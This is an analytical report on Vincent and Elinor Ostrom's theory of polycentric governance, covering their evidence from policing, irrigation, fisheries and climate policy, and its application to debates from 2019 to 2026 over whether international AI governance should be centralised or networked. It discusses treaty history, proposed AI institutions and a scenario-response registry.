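# Polycentric AI governance: Ostrom's ideas applied to regulating AI

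## The Ostroms on cities, shared resources and climate, 1961 to 2012

Polycentric governance is rule by many formally independent authorities that overlap, take account of one another and share some general rules. The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, a married couple, developed the idea over half a century. They first studied city government, then groundwater, fisheries, irrigation and forests. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, applied the idea to climate change in the years before her death in 2012.

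### Many centres, some common rules

In the 1950s many scholars of local government regarded the big American metropolitan areas as chaotic because each had many governments of different sizes, which reformers wanted to merge. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in "The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas" that the apparent chaos might be productive. Public services differ in the scale at which they are cheapest to produce, so no single size of government suits them all. A small town can buy a service from a larger producer and change the contract if the service is poor, an option that a neighbourhood inside a large city lacks. Ostrom and his colleagues thought that whether independent governments work together as a system had to be determined empirically in each case.

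The definition has three parts. Independent centres must each be able to make decisions for their own group. They must adjust to one another by competing, contracting, bargaining or going to court. They must also share a common body of law and custom. Vincent Ostrom stressed these shared rules only later, and in 1972 he conceded that the 1961 article had neglected them. McGinnis, a political scientist who once directed the Ostroms' research centre at Indiana University, recounts this in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016). The shared rules are still the vaguest part of the theory, and McGinnis notes that Vincent Ostrom never spelled them out in any detail.

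Fragmentation is a weaker notion. It means a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership and rules, whether or not they coordinate. A coastal groundwater basin in California, which Elinor Ostrom studied early in her career, illustrates the difference. Private water companies, city utilities and others pumped out so much water that seawater was seeping in. As long as each looked only to its own supply, the arrangement was merely fragmented. It became polycentric when the users, still separate organisations, dealt with one another under common law. They met every month in a private water association, faced each other in court, and asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin.

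Centralisation means placing the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue under a single institution, and it can be partial. A regime complex is a network of three or more international regimes (bodies of agreed rules, often with an organisation attached) that overlap on one issue.

### Police departments and irrigation canals

Much of the Ostroms' evidence concerns public goods and common-pool resources. A public good, such as clean air or the general safety of a neighbourhood, is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that use does not deplete. A common-pool resource, such as groundwater or fish, is also hard to keep people out of, but one user's consumption depletes it. People are tempted to let others pay for public goods and to take too much of a common-pool resource before others do.

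Policing was the first large test. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small departments because they believed large ones had economies of scale. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods under large and small departments in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers did the same in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better across the several indicators they used. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found little of the duplication that worried reformers, since two departments rarely supplied the same service to the same residents. The most efficient areas had many departments dealing directly with the public and a few producers running radio communications and crime laboratories for everyone.

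That last finding is more useful than a general preference for small units, because it suggests that different tasks suit different scales. However, the researchers matched neighbourhoods and could not assign departments to them at random, so unmeasured differences between the places may remain. Residents of the more polycentric areas also reported being more satisfied with their safety and their relations with the police, but McGinnis cautions that one arrangement is rarely best on every measure. Organising across many authorities takes effort, and citizens may not know which official to blame.

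Ostrom's work on natural resources challenged the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders sharing an open pasture would inevitably ruin it. Many readers had concluded from Hardin's argument that governments had to impose rules from outside. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 published case studies and kept the few that recorded who the users were, what rules they followed and what state the resource was in. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them under government management, 33 had devised informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among those run by government agencies.

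Published cases are not a random sample, and the group later collected its own data in Nepal. Wai Fung Lam compared irrigation systems there by their physical condition, how much water reached farmers at the far end of the canal, and crop output. The second measure is useful because farmers near the source can easily take more than their share. After allowing for differences in terrain and environment, he found that farmer-governed systems did better on all three measures. The result held when colleagues extended the database to 229 systems.

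### The eight design principles

Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that successful communities used, but she gave up. The case studies contained 27 different rules about who could join and 112 about who could take what, and the ones that worked in one place failed in another. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she instead described eight features that long-lasting institutions for managing shared resources had in common. She called them design principles, though the fishers and farmers had not consciously followed them when creating their institutions.

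Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list on other researchers' work. They gathered 91 studies and drew 77 separate cases from the more detailed ones. For each principle, they asked whether it was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case counts for a principle if both answers are yes or both are no, and against it otherwise. The last column below gives the ratio of cases for each principle to cases against it. Three principles have two figures because the reviewers split each of them in two.

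| Principle | In a phrase | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource, and where it ends | 5.3 (users); 2.2 (resource) |
| 2. Fit | Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | 5.0 (conditions); 10.0 (contributions) |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help change them | 2.8 |
| 4. Monitoring | Someone checks, and answers to the users | 3.8 (checks exist); 11.7 (monitors answer to users) |
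| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with the offence | 2.3 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Disputes have a cheap, quick, local forum | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside governments let users make their own rules | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Small units sit within larger ones | 2.0 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The evidence was especially strong for monitoring by people who answer to the users, which was present in 28 cases, 27 of them successful. It was weakest for nesting, which was present in 27 successes and 13 failures and was the only principle whose link with success missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. This is awkward for the theory of polycentric governance, because nesting is the principle that connects well-run villages to larger institutions.

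The review came from Indiana University, and Elinor Ostrom commented on the manuscript, so it was not fully independent. To guard against bias, two people scored each study's overall verdict, and the less favourable score stood where they disagreed. Much of the critical literature was theoretical, but some of it raised relevant objections. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, get by with fluid boundaries that they renegotiate as needed, and access to outside markets can undo arrangements that worked while a community was isolated. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete. They had not tested it on large systems beyond the community and were unsure whether it applied there.

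### Climate change without waiting for a treaty

Elinor Ostrom applied polycentricity at the global scale in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a background paper for the World Bank, and returned to the subject the next year in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015), Cole credits the World Bank paper with leading the way for research on climate policy below the global level.

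Ostrom challenged the standard theory of collective action. That theory predicts that because a stable climate is a public good, nobody will pay to cut emissions until some authority forces everyone to. No such authority exists, and negotiations for a global agreement had dragged on for decades. Ostrom replied that cutting emissions also has local benefits. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that burns less fuel may have cleaner air, so some people have a reason to act without waiting for a global agreement. Local action also builds trust that others are doing their part, which is hard to establish between strangers on opposite sides of the world. And when many governments try different policies, each can learn from the others' results.

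Elinor Ostrom could point to climate action at every level. Ten states in the eastern United States had agreed to cut carbon dioxide from power generation by 10 per cent by 2018. When Berkeley, California, offered to finance solar panels and let property owners repay through their taxes, owners applied for the whole $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes. Global schemes, meanwhile, had their own failures. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let companies in developing countries earn credits for emissions they avoided. Some began to make HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, so that they could be paid to get rid of it. Buyers spent more than €4.7 billion on credits for emission cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

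Ostrom was open about the drawbacks of acting below the global level, and listed four.

- Leakage: strict rules in one place push emissions elsewhere. European chemical plants might move to countries without carbon limits, and a ban on logging in one forest can raise timber prices and so encourage felling in another.
- Inconsistent policies: a firm with a new clean technology may find that it fits the rules in too few places to repay the investment.
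- Free riding: some governments and companies go on increasing their emissions while others bear the cost of cuts.
- Inadequate certification: someone must verify that a project really reduces emissions. One study of 93 randomly chosen projects under the Kyoto scheme found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge.

She did not deny that the world needed global policies, and she did not expect an effective polycentric system soon, but she argued that waiting was worse. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on local benefits. Where a cut in emissions is expensive and brings little benefit to the people who make it, free riding becomes a problem again. Much of her evidence on climate also consisted of plans, pledges and young programmes, without the decades of observation behind the work on irrigation.

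### How polycentric systems fail

McGinnis, who favours polycentric governance, gives the fullest account of its characteristic failures. He describes six, several of which arise because the system rewards those who can organise. Small, concentrated groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones, so they gain more from the system and can shift burdens onto the rest. He calls these structural inequities. Groups then defend what they have won, and because many authorities can block a change, reform tends to come in small steps, which he calls incremental bias. His example is American health care, where many early advocates of Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly, hoped it would grow to cover everyone. Its unexpected cost instead created strong opposition to any expansion.

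Complexity also grows, because people keep adding institutions and seldom remove them, until ordinary citizens can no longer navigate the system and experts gain an advantage. Separate policy fields drift apart, each with its own network of insiders, which McGinnis calls deep structural fissures. The public may also lose sight of the system's overall purpose. Efficiency at every scale is a hard goal to rally people around, and different groups want different things from the system. McGinnis calls this problem a lack of normative clarity.

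McGinnis calls the remaining failure, that of coordination, the Achilles' heel of polycentric governance. A polycentric system depends on coordination, but coordination is a public good. Everyone benefits from it and each authority would rather that another did the work, so they are all tempted to provide too little. He answers that a group blocked at one level can try another, and that a visible gap may prompt someone to fill it. This is plausible, but nothing in the theory determines how long it will take.

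### The conditions behind the successes

Laboratory experiments help to explain why the fishers and farmers did better than Hardin expected. Ostrom and two colleagues gave each of eight players tokens to divide between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as it became crowded. A player who held *e* tokens and put *x* of them into the shared investment earned *w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*), where *w* is the fixed return per token, *X* is the total that all eight players put into the shared investment, and *F*(*X*) is what that total yields. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put in a total of 64 tokens, though they would all have earned considerably more at 36. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64 and earned less than predicted.

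The experimenters then let the players talk between rounds. Joint earnings rose sharply, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines reached 90 per cent of the best possible return after subtracting the fines. Talking worked because the players would meet again in the next round and could see from the total whether someone had cheated. In a field version in Colombia, villagers who could talk to each other took less from an imaginary forest than villagers under an outside rule with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection.

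A study of 178 forest user groups in 12 countries found that forests were in better condition where the group regularly monitored its members, whatever its level of trust, dependence on the forest or formal organisation. This is a correlation, and the condition of a forest can also affect how closely it is monitored. Researchers in India found that villages were more likely to hire guards when their forests were already in poor condition.

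Ostrom drew her principles from institutions that had lasted, so any mistakes their members made had been survivable. Farmers who choose a bad rota for sharing water may lose part of a crop, but they can change the rota the next year. Ostrom wrote that no learning can occur without trial and error. She also described an error that affected an entire fishery. The Canadian government managed the northern cod off Newfoundland with a flawed model of the stock, and in the late 1980s it dismissed the warnings of local fishers. The stock collapsed in 1992, and the government had to stop all fishing for it. Smaller units do not fully prevent such failures. Ostrom accepted that rules of thumb learned through long experience can serve people badly during rapid change or sudden shock.

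## One institution or many: the debate that opened in 2019 and 2020

Shackelford and Dockery (2019) applied polycentric governance to AI in *Governing AI*, an article written in October 2019. Both worked at Indiana University, where Shackelford also belonged to the Ostroms' research centre. They observed that state, national and international regulators were all considering rules for AI with little sense of how their efforts could build on one another. In this report's terms, they saw fragmented governance and wanted to make it polycentric. They called for nested governance, in which smaller authorities work within larger ones, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China.

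Nesting, the design principle for which Cox and colleagues found the weakest support, is harder to apply among the United States, the EU and China than within any one of them. An American state is part of a federal system with courts and a constitution. The three powers have only treaties and international organisations above them, so the shared rules that Vincent Ostrom thought essential are limited.

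Shackelford and Dockery paid special attention to self-driving cars, which several levels of government already help regulate. American states license drivers, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic have amended it to allow for automation. Cars are a rather favourable case for polycentric governance because the authorities existed before the technology did, crashes expose a bad system, and a state can keep a car off its roads. A local authority has much less control over a general-purpose AI model that people use over the internet.

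### Asking the history of treaties

A few months later, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looked at what past international agreements suggest about the choice. Their longer version in the journal *Global Policy*, *Fragmentation and the Future*, reaches the same conclusions. It draws on security agreements as well as trade and environmental ones, and also applies the argument to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

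Governments were facing this question at the time. In 2018 Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The result was the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. Meanwhile the UN agencies for labour, telecommunications and culture had begun work on AI, as had the bodies that set rules for shipping and aviation. Many of these organisations were founded long before AI became a policy issue and had no effective means of enforcement.

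Some scholars objected that AI is a collection of different technologies with different risks, so no single body could sensibly govern it. Cihon and colleagues were only partly convinced. They pointed out that governments have ministries for energy and the environment, which also have fuzzy boundaries. A central body could also take on a limited set of linked issues, such as military uses, or govern an input such as large-scale computing power. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree and did not settle on a design. Their caution did not come from hostility to centralisation, since all three had joined a 2019 submission to a UN panel that called for specialised, centralised agencies.

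They weighed six considerations. Two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two could go either way.

### Power and efficiency

Trade is their main example of successful centralisation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has got its members to follow common rules, including the rule that a country must treat all other members equally. Its influence extends well beyond trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

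Environmental policy has no such centre. When two environmental agreements overlap, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Countries were therefore promoting gases under one treaty that they were trying to reduce under another. They did not agree to phase the gases down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which Cihon and colleagues misdate to 2015.

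The WTO also illustrates a drawback of centralisation, because the strength of the trade regime led environmental negotiators to give up useful measures. A powerful AI agency with a narrow mandate might similarly discourage useful measures in human rights or competition law.

The argument from efficiency draws on experience with environmental agreements. Countries have signed hundreds of them, many with their own meetings, reports and secretariat. Lawyers call this treaty congestion, and it is hardest on poor countries, which have few diplomats to send. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI. Meetings took place all over the world, some at the same time, and civil society groups struggled with the cost of taking part. Each international organisation also needed its own machine learning experts, who were in high demand.

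### Slowness, brittleness and the price of broad membership

International institutions take a long time to build. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to enter into force. Trade talks slowed as more countries joined.

| Trade negotiation | Parties | Tariff cut | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 talks | 19 | 26% | 8 months |
| Uruguay Round, from 1986 | 125 | 38% | 91 months |

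The Uruguay Round took more than eleven times as long as the first negotiation. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of having more participants, because the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. The better reason to expect slow progress on AI is that agreement on a new technology tends to be hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Cihon and colleagues thought both conditions closely matched AI. During long talks, the leading developers and states could establish their own practices as the norm.

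An established institution may also be brittle, either unable to adapt when the problem changes or vulnerable to capture by an interest group. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform how it made rules in the 1990s. Critics accused the World Health Organization of bowing to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. One central body gives lobbyists a single target, but in a scattered system only the richest players can send people to every forum. If a flagship AI institution failed publicly, governments might become less willing to try a better one.

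Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails in the same way only if all its parts fail at once. This holds only where several institutions could do the same job, because if one forum handles an issue more or less alone, its failure is enough. They also say that brittleness depends far more on design than on centralisation. Governments can reduce it by requiring regular renegotiation or by including sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless renewed.

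The other drawback is that an agreement can rarely have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a binding treaty, so they settled for national pledges and periodic reviews, with few legal obligations, which let the president join without the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

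Smaller agreements can sometimes get around this. Some scholars credit the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate with winning voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For military AI, governments could negotiate separate treaties on testing, legal liability and limits on use, and a major power that would refuse the full package might sign one or two. But states can then sign the easy parts and leave the rest. The states that lead in AI had already resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare, so Cihon and colleagues expected a central AI body either to restrict its membership or to do without strict rules.

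### Choosing a forum

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating institutions to suit one's interests. A fragmented system makes it easy, and the United States has led most of the successful attempts. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite the developing countries' protests.

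Weaker parties can use the tactic too. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN talks and helped bring about the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. By 2019 campaigners against autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same, because talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had made little progress. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries most able to build them.

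AI companies can also choose among forums. Leading firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority. Cihon and colleagues did not decide whether forum shopping would help or hurt AI governance overall, and their cases are not enough to tell.

### Would AI bodies organise themselves?

The last consideration, policy coordination, brings in Elinor Ostrom's ideas. A central body can prevent conflicting mandates and give governments one place to talk. But separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a central body. Several international organisations have tried to cut emissions in their own fields, often because the parties to the UN climate convention asked them to. The postwar trade agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties eventually came together in the WTO.

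Cihon and colleagues cite Ostrom's 2010 paper for the benefits of acting and experimenting at many scales. They also report the view that a polycentric system can be more creative and legitimate than a centrally coordinated one. They say scholars who hold this view trust a kind of invisible hand to sort out which institution should do what.

They doubted that it would work for AI. Many AI issues depend on one another, and a rule about computing power or data affects almost every use of the technology. The supply of computing power and machine learning expertise is highly concentrated. Great powers can also act like a dominant buyer in a market, supporting the forums they like and withholding support from the others. Even the trade agreements took decades to come together, with long periods of inaction.

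This is a serious objection to applying Ostrom's ideas to AI. McGinnis had already listed structural inequities among the typical failures of polycentric systems, and concentration on this scale makes them more likely. Concentration may also make regulation easier, because a regulator can watch a few large suppliers of computing power more easily than thousands of small ones, and fewer parties have to agree. But agreement then depends on a handful of governments and companies, and most other institutions can do little to influence it.

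### Two recommendations and a test

The first recommendation concerns design. A well-designed central institution with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a bad one that governments could not easily change might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second is to watch the existing system, since it would probably remain fragmented for some time. Cihon and colleagues proposed to monitor three things:

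- Conflict: how far the rules and principles of different institutions contradict one another.
- Coordination: whether the institutions take steps to work together, for instance through joint projects or rules that reinforce each other.
- Gap-filling, which they call "catalyst": whether the system organises itself to deal with problems that no institution yet covers.

They suggested surveys of experts, analysis of the links between institutions, and software that compares official texts. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could then review the findings regularly and help decide whether to centralise further. The test is sensible, but it has no threshold, so a government that found some conflict and a few gaps would still not know whether they were bad enough to justify a new institution.

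The historical method also has limits, since the three researchers selected cases as illustrations and did not systematically compare centralised and fragmented regimes. Cause and effect are hard to separate too. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had strong American support, and Cihon and colleagues accept that these institutions may simply have reflected the power of the states behind them. If so, a central AI body without such support would have little of the WTO's strength. It might also draw political attention away from organisations that already have some experience. The researchers' argument is most useful as a list of what can go wrong under either arrangement, which readers can use to assess the more specific proposals for a world AI agency made from 2023 onwards.

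### What later studies found

Later research bears mainly on conflict and coordination. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) used an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, that listed 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. International organisations became the larger source in 2020.

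Tallberg and colleagues concluded, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp had, that global AI governance was strongly decentralised, because no institution played a role like the WTO's in trade. Their article sets out a research agenda, and the count is only a rough guide, because the total depends heavily on what one includes. An OECD database, for example, listed more than 700 national policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories. We also cannot judge from the number of initiatives whether they conflict.

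In 2024, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, compared eleven AI rulebooks using the OECD's AI principles. It found that governments had imposed different requirements for every principle. Agreement on a principle such as transparency may therefore do little to make compliance easier for a company subject to several sets of rules.

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, give a more hopeful account in *Pragmatic pluralism*. They studied 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (the Pacific economic forum), 85 from ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model sorted the texts by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes,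 including education, work, climate policy and gender equality.

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, extended the claim to 1,041 documents from a wider group of organisations (he counts nine but names eight) that includes the UN, the OECD and NATO. He had expected competition between the United States and China to divide these organisations, but reports that their priorities converged even though their methods differ. On transparency, for example, APEC members emphasise having human officials approve decisions, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls such methods functionally equivalent, meaning that they achieve the same result, and concludes that countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules.

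The documents support the claim about priorities much better than the claim about results. They show what governments say they want, but only evidence from practice could show whether an official's approval and a notice to the public protect people equally well. Some of the themes are so broad that disagreement would be surprising, and the more specific policies can conflict. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data, while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders. Turobov and colleagues regard both as rational responses to different economic needs. They may be right, but a firm that operates in both regions still faces the kind of conflict that the 2020 test was meant to detect.

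Turobov's claim that the organisations reached their priorities independently is also doubtful. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019. Some of the convergence is therefore better evidence of coordination, which is good for a polycentric system but differs from Turobov's claim. Because the project's stated purpose is to challenge the idea of an AI arms race, replication by others would be useful.

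*Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, looks at how the rules connect. It arranges them in a stack, with broad international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. Some documents are "anchors" for others, called "hooks", that build on them. For example, the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies voluntarily describe how they manage risks, is an anchor for other work on risk management. It also connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

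In their draft *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report that the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. The count depends partly on how one divides the layers, and Partnership on AI describes its own map as far from exhaustive.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise an April 2026 discussion of the draft at a forum on AI cooperation. Participants broadly agreed that the problem was differences in terms, definitions and scope, not the growing number of rules in itself. Some said these differences hurt small organisations and public bodies most, because reconciling requirements took effort they could have used to improve their practices. Some added that civil society groups and small organisations found it hard to take part in international standard-setting, much as Cihon, Maas and Kemp had warned. Harmonisation, however,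 might leave everyone with the weakest standard. One suggestion from the discussion was to produce guides showing companies which requirements they already meet by following another framework.

The discussion was anonymous, and the summary does not give the number of participants. The forum was also not neutral, since it had recommended a distributed system the year before. Still, its complaint about definitions is consistent with the comparison of rulebooks, and both suggest that governments coordinate better on general aims than on what companies must do.

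Gap-filling is harder to measure. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted a way to match more than 950 governance documents to lists of risks, mitigations and industry sectors. Such a map can reveal a risk that few documents mention, but not whether anyone acts on the documents that do. That limitation matters most for the two gaps in international law that Cihon and colleagues singled out in 2020: high-level machine intelligence and cyberwarfare that uses AI.

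## Central agencies and networks: the proposals of 2023 to 2026

The best-known proposal for a world AI agency came from the industry. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would oversee work towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea. But *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) reports that the search for a single institution faded within a year. In December 2023, for example, a UN advisory body of 39 experts assumed that there would be several institutions.

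### Four institutions with different jobs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, worked out what international bodies might actually do. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and such bodies would oversee both companies. They listed eight functions, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and divided them among four possible institutions:

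- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps check that they comply.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. One model is Gavi, which does this for vaccines.
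- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need to work on preventing accidents and misuse.

Each proposal has its own difficulties. A body modelled on the IPCC would have much less research to draw on for the risks of advanced AI than the IPCC's scientists, who drew on 14,000 papers for a recent assessment. The Collaborative would have to spread the benefits of AI without spreading models that people could turn into weapons. The Safety Project might not get enough access to companies' models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the labs that build them.

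The Governance Organization is closest to the IAEA idea, and its main problem is getting states to join. Ho and colleagues used aviation as a model, since states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Governments could similarly refuse to import AI from uncertified countries. Compliance checks could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, but states would find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks.

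A few countries dominate the supply of chips and cloud computing, which would help inspectors. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An agency that watched only the largest data centres would therefore see the newest models but could miss older, still dangerous capabilities once they became cheap to reproduce.

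The plan by Ho and colleagues is less centralised than the comparison with the IAEA suggests, because it would centralise some functions separately and leaves open whether existing organisations could take them on. Others have proposed bodies with even narrower tasks. For example, an article in Noema magazine proposed a global AI observatory that would begin by setting up a standardised database of incidents.

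### The call by Finland and Norway

The idea of a new institution returned in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries initially signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among those 20. By mid-October more than 30 countries had joined.

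The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution. The institution could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold, which the signatories did not define.

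The call includes a request to companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company cannot make testing compulsory for its competitors. National laws would be the obvious way to do that, yet the call includes no request for them. Its request to states is only to explore a central institution. The call therefore fits a polycentric system quite well, with duties for companies, governments and a possible world body.

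Later statements also leave open the choice between a central agency and a network. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Supporters of either approach could agree with that.

### The case for networks without Ostrom

Klein and Patrick expected a regime complex, in which no institution has authority over the others, and thought it suited AI for three reasons. Governments can divide the work, which helps because they have to make progress on several problems at once. They can choose different members for different problems, including everyone in discussions of access to AI and a smaller group in discussions of security. They can also begin with voluntary agreements instead of spending years on a treaty.

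They also acknowledged that, with nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate work or leave gaps, and dissatisfied states can go forum shopping. They cited cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers had left its governance extremely fragmented. They recommended that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. Vincent Ostrom had also come to regard shared rules as essential.

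Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, also preferred to strengthen existing institutions, because rivalry between states made a powerful new one unlikely. In Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025), Kerry and co-authors proposed a "network of networks" in which global standards bodies are important. They wanted more governments, companies and civil society groups, especially from low- and middle-income countries, to take part in these bodies so that the standards would be more legitimate and meet different needs.

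Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, replied to the Finnish and Norwegian call. Komaitis considered its demands for testing, standards and incident reporting essential but had doubts about the new institution. Komaitis's model is the internet, which grew without a central authority. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries allocate the numbers that identify devices.

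Internet security is the more useful part of the analogy. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. Networks, industries and countries then set up their own incident-response teams. In 1990 they gained a forum, FIRST, for exchanging information across borders. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop the same way, with comparable tests, shared incident reports and controlled access to models.

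Komaitis concedes that AI has "a far more concentrated architecture" than the internet. A few companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise, so governments may depend on them for the evidence needed to regulate them. This weakens the analogy, because a response team could inspect its own network after an attack, whereas an AI safety institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or the law requires it. Governments with jurisdiction over the developers, above all those of the United States and China, are best placed to pass such a law. A network of institutes could make good use of access, but most of its members could not force developers to grant it.

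### Proposals that build on Ostrom

Other authors cite Elinor Ostrom directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) uses her work on water and fisheries, along with the Brookings proposal, to argue that distributed governance may suit AI better than a hierarchy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites her to argue that overlapping authorities make a system more resilient. It proposes that treaties and standards bodies coordinate on existential risks and basic rights, while societies remain free to differ on much of the rest. Ostrom's cases are weaker evidence about rival states, because such states may gain from one another's failure.

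*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an article in *Global Public Policy and Governance*, applies Ostrom's design principles to that rivalry. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, it covers the United States, China and the EU and recommends several independent mechanisms that interact at different levels. The three powers would agree on monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. International organisations would supply reliable information and help build trust.

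The article treats global AI governance much like a common-pool resource. None of the three powers can stop the others from trying to shape how AI develops, but only one can become dominant. The comparison is awkward because farmers who share a canal all want it to keep working, even though they compete for its water. A power that expects to become dominant has little reason to accept limits. The case for cooperation is stronger if it rests on dangers that all three want to avoid, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks by criminals.

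### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha (2026) makes a more concrete proposal in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests and conditions for releasing a model. Mengesha argues that they neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators should do together if prevention fails. The proposed Scenario Response Registry would have them work this out in advance, in four steps.

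1. An independent panel with rotating members compiles a library of scenarios and the harm that each could cause. A public authority maintains the registry.
2. AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it.
3. Reviewers compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. The scenarios can be widely available while the plans remain confidential.
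4. Participants rehearse the scenarios in regular exercises. The panel uses lessons from these drills and from real incidents to update the library.

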